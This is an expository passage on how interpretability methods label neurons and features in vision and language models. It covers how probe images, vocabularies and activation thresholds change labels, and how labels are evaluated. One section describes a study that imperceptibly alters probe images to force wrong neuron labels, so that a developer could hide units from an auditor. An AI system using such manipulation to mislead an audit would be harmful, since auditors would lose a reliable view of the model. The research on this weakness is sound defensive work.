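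The language model does what a Mechanical Turk worker did in 2014, but it receives only the captions, not the images or the activations. Whatever BLIP leaves out of the captions is lost, and Bai and colleagues expect the method to miss purely visual properties such as contrast. In one of the method's failures, the unit probably responds to line patterns that run through pictures of nature, but the captions describe the nature. In another, the unit probably responds to animal ears, but the label doesn't mention ears and wrongly adds that something is "resting".

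The third step can catch mistakes of association, such as labeling a unit "zebra" when it responds to stripes. Pictures drawn for "striped patterns" should activate that unit at least as much as pictures drawn for "zebra". But the step can only choose among GPT-3.5's five candidates, so it can't find stripes if they aren't on the list. In a study of 200 units, it raised the average human rating only slightly, from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, and it changed nothing in the earliest of the four layers.

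Crops can also remove useful information, so Bai and colleagues use whole images as well. For one unit in an early layer of ResNet-50, the crops alone suggest "blue", while the whole images suggest "aquatic", which they consider more nuanced. Oikarinen and Weng had counted nearly the same change, from "blue" to "underwater", as an error. A unit this early in the network depends on only a small patch of the image, so "blue" may well be the better label here too.

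Crowd workers picked Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best of four in about half of all cases, more than twice as often as CLIP-Dissect's. But Describe-and-Dissect takes 38.8 seconds per unit, so it would need about 42 hours to label the five layers that CLIP-Dissect labels in under four minutes.

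## How the choice of images and words changes the label

In every method described so far, a unit's label depends on both the probe images and the concept vocabulary. The images determine which of the unit's responses a researcher sees, and the vocabulary determines which words the method can use to describe them. Network Dissection takes both from the same dataset, while CLIP-Dissect lets a user change either one separately.

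### One unit, several labels

In an invented example, a unit responds to stripes of any kind. One researcher runs 1,000 animal photographs through the network and counts the 50 that activate the unit most as active. A second researcher does the same with 1,000 street photographs. Both score each label by its IoU over whole images, which is the number of active images that fit the label divided by the number of images that are active, fit the label, or both.

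| Probe set | Label | Images that fit | Active images that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | zebra | 45 | 40 | 0.73 |
| animals | tiger | 15 | 10 | 0.18 |
| animals | stripes | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| streets | crosswalk | 36 | 34 | 0.65 |
| streets | awning | 40 | 16 | 0.22 |
| streets | stripes | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |

If the vocabulary contains "stripes", both researchers give the unit that label. Without that word, the first labels it "zebra" and the second "crosswalk". If "zebra" is also missing, the first researcher's best label is "tiger", with a much lower score.

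More varied images help only partly. If the researchers pool their photographs and the unit responds equally strongly in both sets, there are 100 active images, and the IoU of "zebra" falls to 40/105 = 0.38. The low score is a useful sign that the label fits poorly, but the IoU of "crosswalk" also falls, to 0.33, so "zebra" remains the best-scoring label until someone adds "stripes" to the list.

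Because a fixed top fraction counts as active, each set would still have 50 active images even if neither contained any stripes. These might show fences and bookshelves, and the unit would get a label for those. Network Dissection's threshold also counts a fixed top fraction as active.

### Two sets of annotated photographs

In their first paper, Bau and colleagues warned that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden's vocabulary "will not score well for interpretability". This also affects comparisons between networks, because a network with such units will appear to have fewer detectors.

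Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of annotated images affects the labels. They ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet-18 scene classifier, once with only the ADE20K part of Broden (19,733 images) and once with only the Pascal part (10,103 images). In the last convolutional layer, 123 units passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 in both runs.

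| Unit | Label with ADE20K | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 37 | boat | 0.043 | boat | 0.213 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

About half of the 123 units got very different labels. The count is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix, probably because of borderline cases such as related objects. In many of the conflicts, one label barely passes the cut-off, like "tent" for unit 257, and the other is more trustworthy. Scores can differ even when the labels agree. Unit 37 is a boat detector in both runs, but its IoU is five times higher with Pascal.

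One possible explanation is that these units are polysemantic and each dataset reveals a different part of what they do. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this for the 69 units in the appendix and found that only 7 score above 0.04 for both of their labels. That rules out two strong responses for most of them, but a unit with one strong response and several weaker ones could easily fail the check.

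Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference in content between the two datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. Since the mask has a fixed size and ADE20K has few dogs, much of the mask for a unit that responds to dogs would have to fall on something else in that dataset.

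ADE20K and Pascal each come with their own vocabulary, so the experiment changes the words along with the probe images. Some conflicts are only about wording. For example, unit 318 is labeled "computer" with one dataset and "TV" with the other, and it may well respond to screens. The study also tested Network Dissection on only one network.

To avoid the problem, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data, and they propose a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the last layer of the scene network and retrained it on the probe images to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of these predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with its own test images, the figure was 89.3%. By this measure, ADE20K is a better probe set than Pascal for the scene network, but still not a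 close match to its training data.

The advice is hard to follow for methods that need annotations, because there are few annotated datasets. Following it also doesn't guarantee an accurate label. INVERT used ImageNet images on an ImageNet-trained network and still labeled the unit for Chinese watermarks "African chameleon", because its vocabulary had no better word.

### Changing one at a time

With CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng could vary the images and the words separately. They labeled the output units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and scored how close each label's meaning was to the class name, with 1 meaning identical.

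| Probe images | Vocabulary | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 20,000 common words | 0.526 |
| Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.395 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | 0.366 |
| ImageNet validation | 10,000 common words | 0.470 |
| ImageNet validation | 3,000 common words | 0.416 |
| ImageNet validation | Broden's concepts | 0.420 |
| ImageNet validation | the 1,000 class names | 0.975 |

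Replacing the ImageNet images with CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories, lowers the similarity by 0.16. Cutting the vocabulary from 20,000 words to 3,000 lowers it by 0.11. Adding Broden's images to ImageNet's leaves the similarity almost unchanged, at 0.523, presumably because the ImageNet images already showed what these units respond to.

A longer word list helps mainly because it is more likely to contain the right word. Broden's list of about 1,200 concepts does as well as a list of 3,000 common words. The shortest list, the 1,000 class names, gives by far the best result because it includes every correct answer. For a hidden unit, nobody knows the correct words in advance.

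Adding words does not always improve a label. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could learn Broden's concepts from the features of a standard image network. They scored each concept by average precision, adjusted so that rare and common concepts are comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene classes that researchers use these concepts to explain. "Bathroom", for example, was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub". They argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class it explains. Their argument is about whole classes, but it is also relevant to single units, because a match between a unit and a concept is more likely to be an accident if the concept is hard to learn from the network's features.

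### Naming dog breeds from pictures without dogs

CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but when Oikarinen and Weng used its training images as the probe set, CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed for 46 of the 118 output units that detect dog breeds and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. Random guessing among the breeds would get about one right. CLIP-Dissect correctly named the little blue heron and great white heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

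Network Dissection could not label a heron unit from images that contain no herons, because the IoU of a concept that appears in no image is 0. MILAN would describe the dolphins in the images. CLIP-Dissect succeeds because the unit's activations and CLIP's ratings both vary by degree. The heron unit is a little more active on some dolphin pictures than on others, perhaps because of the water, the colour or a long curved shape. CLIP also rates some dolphin pictures as slightly more heron-like than others. If these are the same pictures, CLIP-Dissect can find the word "heron".

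The word does not have to fit the pictures well. With the settings that Oikarinen and Weng chose for SoftWPMI, the method ranks words by how well they fit this unit's top images compared with their average fit for all the units in the layer. In this invented example, the top images are dolphins:

| Word | Fit for this unit's images | Average fit for all units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| killer whale | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
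| little blue heron | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 10 |

"Killer whale" describes this unit's top pictures a hundred times better than "little blue heron" does, but it describes the top pictures of some other units even better. "Little blue heron" becomes the label because, although it describes these pictures poorly, it describes them ten times better than it describes those of other units.

The result shows that a unit's weak responses carry information about what it detects, and that CLIP's measure of visual similarity resembles that of a classifier trained on ImageNet. Both models were trained on large numbers of ordinary photographs.

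It also produces labels that nobody can check on the images they came from. No image shows a heron, so the label "little blue heron" has a recall of 0 and an undefined precision. A person who looked at the dolphins and dinosaurs would reject this label, although it is correct, and could not distinguish it from the wrong labels that the same procedure gave the other 72 dog-breed units. Oikarinen and Weng could count the successes only because output units have official names. To check the same label on a hidden unit, someone would have to find pictures of herons and test the unit on them.

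### Altering the probe images

Altering the probe images can also change a neuron's label, even when the images look the same to a person. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the probe images and ran Network Dissection and MILAN again on the same network. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 5 brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

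They counted a Network Dissection label as changed if the word was different, and a MILAN description as changed if its BERTScore with the original was 0.642 or lower, a cut-off they derived from 500 pairs they had judged by hand. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the noise changed about 6% of the Network Dissection labels and 29% of the MILAN descriptions. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, which people still can't see, the figures were 18% and 42%. Labels and descriptions were much more stable in layers near the input. Part of the gap may arise because Network Dissection chooses from a short list of words, while MILAN can move to a new phrase after any small change in its 15 images.

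Srivastava and colleagues then altered images deliberately to change a unit's label. For a unit labeled "bus", they adjusted the pixels of selected images so that the unit became less active on buses and more active on a target such as beds. They changed each pixel by at most a few brightness levels. After they altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, Network Dissection relabeled one such unit in the VGG-16 as "bed", with an IoU of 0.17, a respectable score for the method. MILAN's description also changed from "buses" to "beds" after they altered 800 of its 36,500 probe images.

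The attack changed the Network Dissection labels of 96% of the tested units in that layer, with changes of at most 4 brightness levels in under 10% of the images. Forcing a specific wrong label worked for 49% of the units. Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials were vulnerable, and those for colours and textures were less so. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 51 units, and the attack targets one unit at a time, so the results do not show that a single altered probe set could relabel a whole layer. The attacker must also be able to compute how each pixel affects the unit, which normally requires the network's weights.

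Srivastava and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks for units that respond to particular skin colours but has to use images supplied by the developer. The developer could hide such units by altering the images. Checking the network's accuracy on the altered images would not reveal much, since accuracy fell by less than 2% in their test. A unit's label is in a sense still right, because the unit does respond to the altered pictures of beds, but it is wrong about ordinary photographs, which are what the auditor wants to know about.

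### Different text collections

Labels also depend on the probe set in language models, where the probe set is a collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex, and that the same is true of weighted combinations of neurons. The sentences that activate a neuron most may share a clear theme in one collection and a different theme in another.

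Bolukbasi and colleagues give two reasons why the sentences that most activate a BERT neuron can suggest different concepts in different datasets. One is the geometry of BERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. The other is that common text datasets cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. If all the sentences come from an encyclopedia, the ones that activate a neuron most will share features of encyclopedia entries, just as the stripe unit's top images were zebras in one set and crosswalks in the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing any hypothesis about a neuron on several datasets.

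*SAEBench* (2025), a later set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, takes the examples for its descriptions from web text. A language model writes a description of each feature from these examples, and another uses the description to predict which of 14 web-text sequences activate the feature. A high score therefore shows only that the description works on web text.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four collections directly: the Pile, a large mixed collection that is often used to train language models; C4, which consists of web pages; Wikipedia; and computer code from GitHub. They described and scored about 250 features per experiment from sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. To see whether a feature keeps its score, they used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that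 comes from lasting differences between features. It is close to 1 if every feature scores the same each time and around 0 if one score says nothing about the next.

The table shows two kinds of score, simulation and detection. Simulation is the scoring method of Bills and colleagues. In detection, a language model only has to judge which excerpts activate the feature.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
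|---|---|---|---|---|
| text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| random sample from one collection | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

A feature's score on one collection is a poor predictor of its score on another. On Pythia, the mean simulation score stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across the four collections, even though individual features' scores moved up and down. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should score badly on Wikipedia. To rule out that explanation, van der Ben and colleagues point out that features' scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar web text. But the Pile also contains scientific papers, legal documents and code, so the two are not that similar.

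The second row of the table gives a stronger reason to doubt that the text collection caused the changes in scores. Drawing a new random sample from the same collection changed the scores about as much as switching collections did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a different kind of text from the noise of using few examples. It also doesn't show that features get different labels on different text, whereas the units' labels did change in the ResNet-18 study. The descriptions stayed similar by BERTScore and embedding similarity even where the scores changed a lot, although these automatic measures can understate real differences.

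Language-model explainers have no fixed word list, so the closest equivalent to changing the vocabulary is changing the model that writes the description. When van der Ben and colleagues replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini, features' scores were much more stable than when the example texts changed.

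## Strong responses and the rest of a neuron's behaviour

A label also depends on which of a unit's responses a method takes into account. All four vision methods use only the strongest ones.

| Method | Responses it uses |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations | the top 0.5% of the unit's activation values |
| MILAN | the 15 images that activate the unit most |
| CLIP-Dissect | the 100 images that activate the unit most |

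These methods all assume that a unit's strongest responses show what the unit is for. This saves a lot of work, because a person or a captioner has to look at only a few images, and those images usually have something obvious in common. But a unit whose strongest responses are all to lamps may also respond to many other things.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 probe images show lamps. A researcher sorts the images by how strongly they activate a unit and tries three thresholds.

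| Images counted as active | Lamps among them | Share of active images that show lamps | Share of all lamp images that are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 60 | 57 | 95% | 6% |
| top 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 30% |
| top 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 80% |

The unit's strongest responses are clearly to lamps, which appear in 57 of its top 60 images, so it easily passes the 75% test from the hand-reading study. But it also responds to many other things. The loose threshold includes 9,200 images of them, and the strict one misses 94% of the lamps. The unit's activation is still informative, since an image in the top 10,000 is eight times as likely to show a lamp as a randomly chosen one.

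### The dispute over "object detectors"

Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if it passed the 75% test for an object. Bau and colleagues used the name for units that matched an object with an IoU above 0.04. Gale and colleagues asked whether such units can actually detect objects, that is, tell images of an object from all other images.

They ran the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They then examined 233 units in the last convolutional layer, 2,738 in the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the one after that (fc7). They computed several measures of how well each unit picks out a single ImageNet class:

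- **Top-60 share:** the share of the unit's 60 most activating images that belong to the class. This approximates the hand-reading test.
- **CCMAS** (class-conditional mean activation selectivity): (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class and μ₂ its mean activation on all other images. It is 1 if only images of the class activate the unit.
- **Hit rate without errors:** the share of the class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class. A perfect detector scores 1.
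- **Maximum informedness:** the share of the class's images above a threshold minus the share of all other images above it, at the threshold where this difference is largest.

The first two measures suggest that some units are very selective. In fc7, 14 units had a top-60 share above 0.9, and 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9. But the highest hit rate without errors in any hidden unit was only 0.08.

CCMAS is misleading because many units are inactive on most images, which makes μ₂ very small. If only one image activates a unit, the unit's CCMAS is 1, even if that image's class has a thousand others. The hidden unit with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had only 11 images of its class among the 100 images that activated it most.

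One fc6 unit closely resembles the invented lamp unit. Of its top 60 images, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so it counts as a Monarch detector by the 75% test. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarch photographs in the dataset, and 72 of the others do not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82) show something other than a Monarch. The corresponding figure was at least 96% for every hidden unit they tested.

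In another test, volunteers looked at 100 images generated to activate each unit as strongly as possible and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, but for only 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3% of those in fc6. When volunteers agreed on an object for a unit in that convolutional layer, it matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph in only about a third of cases.

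To see whether newer networks do better, Gale and colleagues tested units that Network Dissection had labeled "bus" in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses.

| Network | Training images | Units labeled "bus" | Most buses in any unit's top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Places | 7 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet | Places | 17 | 41 |
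| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 25 | 58 |

All these units responded more strongly to buses than to other images on average. The best VGG-16 unit had a mean activation of 158 for buses and 15 for everything else, but nearly half of the other images activated it to some degree. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" had no buses among its top 100 images. Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

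### What the labels claim

The best reply is that Network Dissection's label "bus" means only that the regions where the unit is most active overlap with buses better than with any other concept in Broden. A unit that responds to rows of windows or to large wheels can get this label, and it will also respond to trams and trucks. Whole photographs are also an imperfect test of such a unit, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label. If a bus stands behind a traffic light in a photograph labeled "traffic light", a response to the bus counts as a false alarm.

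The choice of classes can also make a good unit look bad. ImageNet divides dogs into 118 breeds, and Gale and colleagues scored the AlexNet units against one class at a time. A perfect dog detector would respond to all the breeds equally, so when it was scored against any one breed, over 99% of the images above its threshold would count as false alarms. The Monarch unit is still a poor detector, however, because it also misses many Monarchs.

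A unit can also have a high false-alarm figure because its class is rare. The airplane unit that Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested in 2020 separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, but half of its test images showed airplanes. If the unit makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, and one photograph in 1,000 shows an airplane, it would respond to about 144 of the other 999. Over 99% of the images above the threshold would then not show airplanes. The same unit could therefore have both figures, and which one matters depends on whether the reader wants to know how well the unit separates two kinds of image or what an image that activates it probably shows.

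Gale and colleagues accept that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that a unit might reasonably qualify if, at some threshold, it responds to most images of the object and most of its responses are to the object. The Monarch unit does not meet this standard at either of its two reported thresholds. The reply therefore defends the labels better than it defends the term "object detector". Even if a unit's strongest responses overlap with buses in Broden's images, the label "bus" may not help much in predicting which photographs activate the unit.

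### Beyond the top 0.1% of images

Oikarinen and Weng tested how well CLIP-Dissect's labels fit images further down a unit's ranking of responses. They took the most interpretable units from two layers of a ResNet-18 and two of a ResNet-50, and displayed random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each unit's responses. The labels mostly fitted the images in the top 0.1%, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours and other simple features held up better than labels for objects.

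Part of the explanation is that the probe set has too few suitable images. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 (0.1%) for each class, so even a perfect detector for one class would have 450 images of other things in its top 1%. Those images would barely activate a perfect detector, however, so a fair check also has to look at the activation values. Oikarinen and Weng think some units probably do different things at different activation levels, and say that current methods, including their own, mostly cannot show this.

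### A separate label for each range

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) introduces a method that describes several activation levels of the same unit separately. The method extends Mu and Andreas's in three steps.

1. **Divide the activations into ranges.** Collect all of the unit's non-zero activation values over the probe images. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values, then divides them into five ranges.
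2. **Make a mask for each range.** Mark the pixels where the unit's activation lies between the lowest and highest value of the range. Stronger activations count as outside the mask, just like weaker ones.
3. **Find a formula for each range.** Search for the logical formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with the mask.

La Rosa and colleagues preferred k-means to ranges of equal size because a fixed boundary could split the responses to a single concept. They chose five ranges because more ranges mostly repeated the same labels. Five searches per unit would have taken too long with the original beam search, so they skipped formulas whose estimated highest IoU was too low. This cut the exact calculations per search from about 40,000 to about 130, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

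La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-161, both trained on scenes. In the lower ranges they often found formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fit almost every image. In untrained networks they found the same kind of formula in all five ranges. They therefore treat these formulas as default labels, which the search returns when the activations in a range do not follow any particular concept.

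| Range | Mean IoU, ResNet-18 | Units with a default label, ResNet-18 | Units with a default label, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

In ResNet-18, the IoU is highest in the activation range where the labels are least informative. Weak activations and common colours both cover large parts of the images, so they overlap a lot even if the unit does not respond to colour. IoU scores are therefore not comparable between ranges. In the highest range, on average only 22% of the active pixels lie in the regions the formula describes.

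The two networks differ because the ResNet-18 layer sets negative values to zero, while the DenseNet-161 layer keeps them. In both networks, default labels are most common where activations are close to zero, which is the lowest range in ResNet-18 and the middle one in DenseNet-161. The most negative activations in DenseNet-161 usually have specific labels, but a method that uses only the highest activations misses them.

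La Rosa and colleagues found two patterns in how a unit's labels change from its weakest to its strongest activations. In some units, the labels become more specific as the activation rises. One such unit responds to streets throughout, but in increasingly specific surroundings. Weaker activations also often lie around the object that causes the strongest ones. Other units have unrelated labels in different activation ranges, such as one that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

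La Rosa and colleagues read the formulas of 128 units and judged about 85% of them polysemantic across all five activation ranges. Mu and Andreas had counted 31% using only the strongest activations. The newer count classifies units as polysemantic much more readily, because a single unrelated label is enough. La Rosa and colleagues describe their judgements as subjective and the figures as only an indication. The remaining 15% of units responded to related concepts at every level, so a label based on their strongest responses is a fairly good summary.

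The weaker activations also affect the network's output. La Rosa and colleagues found that masking the activations in any one of the four upper ranges changed 11.6% to 13.8% of the network's predictions. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7%, and masking the top 0.5% of activations, which Mu and Andreas used, changed 12.9%. The lower ranges contain far more values, so a single weak activation doesn't necessarily matter as much as a strong one. But a description of the top 0.5% leaves out much of what the network uses.

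### Choosing examples for a language model

The same choice arises when a language model writes the descriptions. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the five text excerpts with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues compared this kind of selection with two alternatives, using more than 500 features from a sparse autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. They asked another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe each feature from 40 short excerpts, which were either the most activating ones, a random sample of all activating ones, or an equal number from each of several activation levels.

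They scored the descriptions in three ways, using activating excerpts from all levels and excerpts that did not activate the feature. Detection means picking out the excerpts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked words in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. The embedding score uses a smaller model to measure how similar each excerpt is to the description. A random description scores about 0.51 on all three.

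| Excerpts used for the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| most activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| equal numbers from each level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

These are medians, and the differences are small. Half of the features scored between 0.64 and 0.83 for fuzzing when the description came from the most activating excerpts. The choice of excerpts mattered about as much as their number, since using 40 excerpts instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76. The most activating excerpts actually did better on the embedding score.

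The similar medians hide different kinds of error. Descriptions based on the most activating excerpts were better at ruling out text that does not activate the feature, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues illustrate both sides with two features:

- **Buffers.** From the most activating excerpts, Llama described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A sample from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", the name of a television character, and the description mentioned both. Its detection score was 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the narrower description.
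- **Food.** From the most activating excerpts, Llama described another feature as text about food, often leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89. From the whole range, it produced a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, hardly better than chance.

The label "buffer" is too narrow because it is based only on the feature's strongest responses. The food feature shows why researchers still use only those. Its weaker activations apparently had no clear pattern, or one that Llama could not find in 40 excerpts, and they obscured the pattern in the strong ones. The vague description resembles the default labels that La Rosa and colleagues found at low activations in image networks. They describe each activation range separately, which would avoid mixing strong and weak responses but leave the reader with several descriptions for every feature.

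Paulo and colleagues point out that a researcher who also scores descriptions on the most activating excerpts would never notice what the descriptions leave out. The description of a buffer fits the strongest activations well, and the test would contain no examples of "Buffy".

Even a description of the strongest responses may depend on which examples were sampled. Van der Ben and colleagues included a score called purity, which measures whether a feature's high activations occur only with the concept in its description. This is close to a test of whether the feature responds to little else. Like the simulation scores, purity was unstable when they redrew the examples, with an intraclass correlation of −0.01 for Pythia-160M and −0.08 for Apertus-8B.

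Repeated draws also changed which features seemed easiest to describe. The ten features with the highest purity, simulation or detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who picks the best-described features for closer study could therefore get a different set each time. The experiment did not compare strong examples with examples from the whole range, so it does not show whether wider sampling would make the scores more stable.

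## How to tell whether a label is right

Researchers have judged the labels of the vision methods in four main ways. They ask people whether a label fits the images that activate the unit most, compare it with a caption that people wrote, try the method on output units whose class they know, or generate pictures from the label and run them through the network. A method's rank can depend on the test. MILAN came first in its own paper's comparison with human captions, but last when Kopf and colleagues tested three methods with generated pictures.

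### Ratings and captions

Oikarinen and Weng ran a typical rating study for CLIP-Dissect. They took 200 random units from each of five layers in a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, or every unit if the layer had fewer. For each unit, three Mechanical Turk workers saw the label and the ten images that activate the unit most, then rated their agreement with the label from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.57, and ratings were highest in the earliest and latest layers.

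As a baseline, ten units per layer each got a random word from the vocabulary. These words averaged 2.61, and CLIP-Dissect's labels score only about 40% of the way from there to a perfect 5. A random English word should almost never fit ten images, so Oikarinen and Weng take the high baseline as a sign of noise in crowd ratings. Careful raters also disagree. In the smaller study, two evaluators could answer yes, maybe or no. Their answers matched for 68.4% of the units, and for only 2.4% did one say yes and the other no.

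More raters would reduce the noise, but they would still see only the top images, so they could not notice a label that is too broad.

Comparing labels with human captions, as Hernandez and colleagues did with BERTScore, has the same weakness, since the caption writers also see only the top images. The comparison also assumes that each unit has one correct description, which Oikarinen and colleagues doubt for polysemantic units and for visual patterns without names. MILAN's three annotators often wrote quite different captions for the same unit, and it is unclear which caption a method should match.

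### Units whose class is known

Output units avoid both problems, because the unit for dalmatians has the correct label "dalmatian" by design. CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the output units correctly in its most favourable test. There are several reasons to expect less from the same method on hidden units:

- Training pushes an output unit to respond to one class and to nothing else. Nothing pushes a hidden unit to respond to a single thing.
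- The class has an English name, and the researcher can put it in the vocabulary. A hidden unit may respond to something that has no name.
- The ImageNet validation set contains 50 pictures of each class, whereas it may contain few pictures of whatever activates a hidden unit.
- An output unit depends on the whole image, so naming the main object is usually right. A hidden unit in an early layer may respond only to the object's stripes.

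In a study by Gale and colleagues, volunteers agreed on a common theme far more often for AlexNet's output units than for its hidden units.

Oikarinen and Weng also used known classes to test labels of hidden units. For each ImageNet photograph, they found the unit in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's prediction, and guessed the class whose name was closest in meaning to that unit's label. The guess was right for 10.28% of the photographs with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.36% with Network Dissection's and 2.31% with MILAN's. Random guessing would get 0.1%. Even perfect labels would not score very high, because a unit that responds to water can help the network recognize a boat. The test can therefore rank methods, but not measure what share of the labels is right.

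### Writing every test as a comparison of two lists

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues show that most of these tests have the same form, which they call NeuronEval. Each test compares two lists of numbers, with one entry per probe input in each:

- The activation vector a contains the unit's activation on every input.
- The concept vector c contains, for every input, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the label fits it.

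The label's score is a function s(a, c) of the neuron's activations a and the concept vector c. Oikarinen and colleagues fit 19 earlier studies into this form. The studies differ in the function, the probe set, the source of the concept vector (people, an annotated dataset, a model or an image generator) and what each entry of a and c represents (a whole input, a pixel or a token). Network Dissection, for example, uses IoU over pixels and takes the concept vector from human annotations. Comparing a label with a human caption does not fit the form, because it compares two texts and ignores the activations.

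In the first section's example, the six pictures show, in order, a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates only on pets, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

| Label | Concept vector | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 3/6 = 0.5 |

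Recall is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is 1 for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only IoU scores the correct label, "pet", above all the others, because it falls both when a label misses active inputs and when it covers inactive ones.

Workers who rate a neuron's top images judge whether the label fits only those images, not the rest of the dataset. The fraction of top images that fit the label is the label's recall, so "animal" and "pet" get the same score if every animal in those images is a pet.

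### Taking labels away and adding wrong ones

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests, which any sensible scoring function should pass.

1. **Missing labels.** Start with the concept vector of the correct label and change each 1 to 0 with a probability of one half. The result behaves like a label that is too narrow.
2. **Extra labels.** Start with the same vector and change randomly chosen zeros to ones until there are about twice as many ones. The result behaves like a label that is too broad.

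Both changes make the label worse, so the score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each scoring function to run from 0 to 1, then measure the share of units for which the score falls by more than 0.001. A function passes if this share is above 90% in both tests. It must pass for real units, in eight settings with vision and language models, and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

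Many functions fail on rare concepts. In an invented example, a unit activates on 50 of 50,000 images and the correct label fits exactly those 50, so every function in the table gives it a score of 1. The missing-labels version fits only 25 of those images, and the extra-labels version fits all 50 plus another 50 on which the unit is inactive.

| Function | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
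|---|---|---|
| recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC as INVERT calculates it | 0.9998 | 0.75 |
| AUC with the roles of unit and label swapped | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

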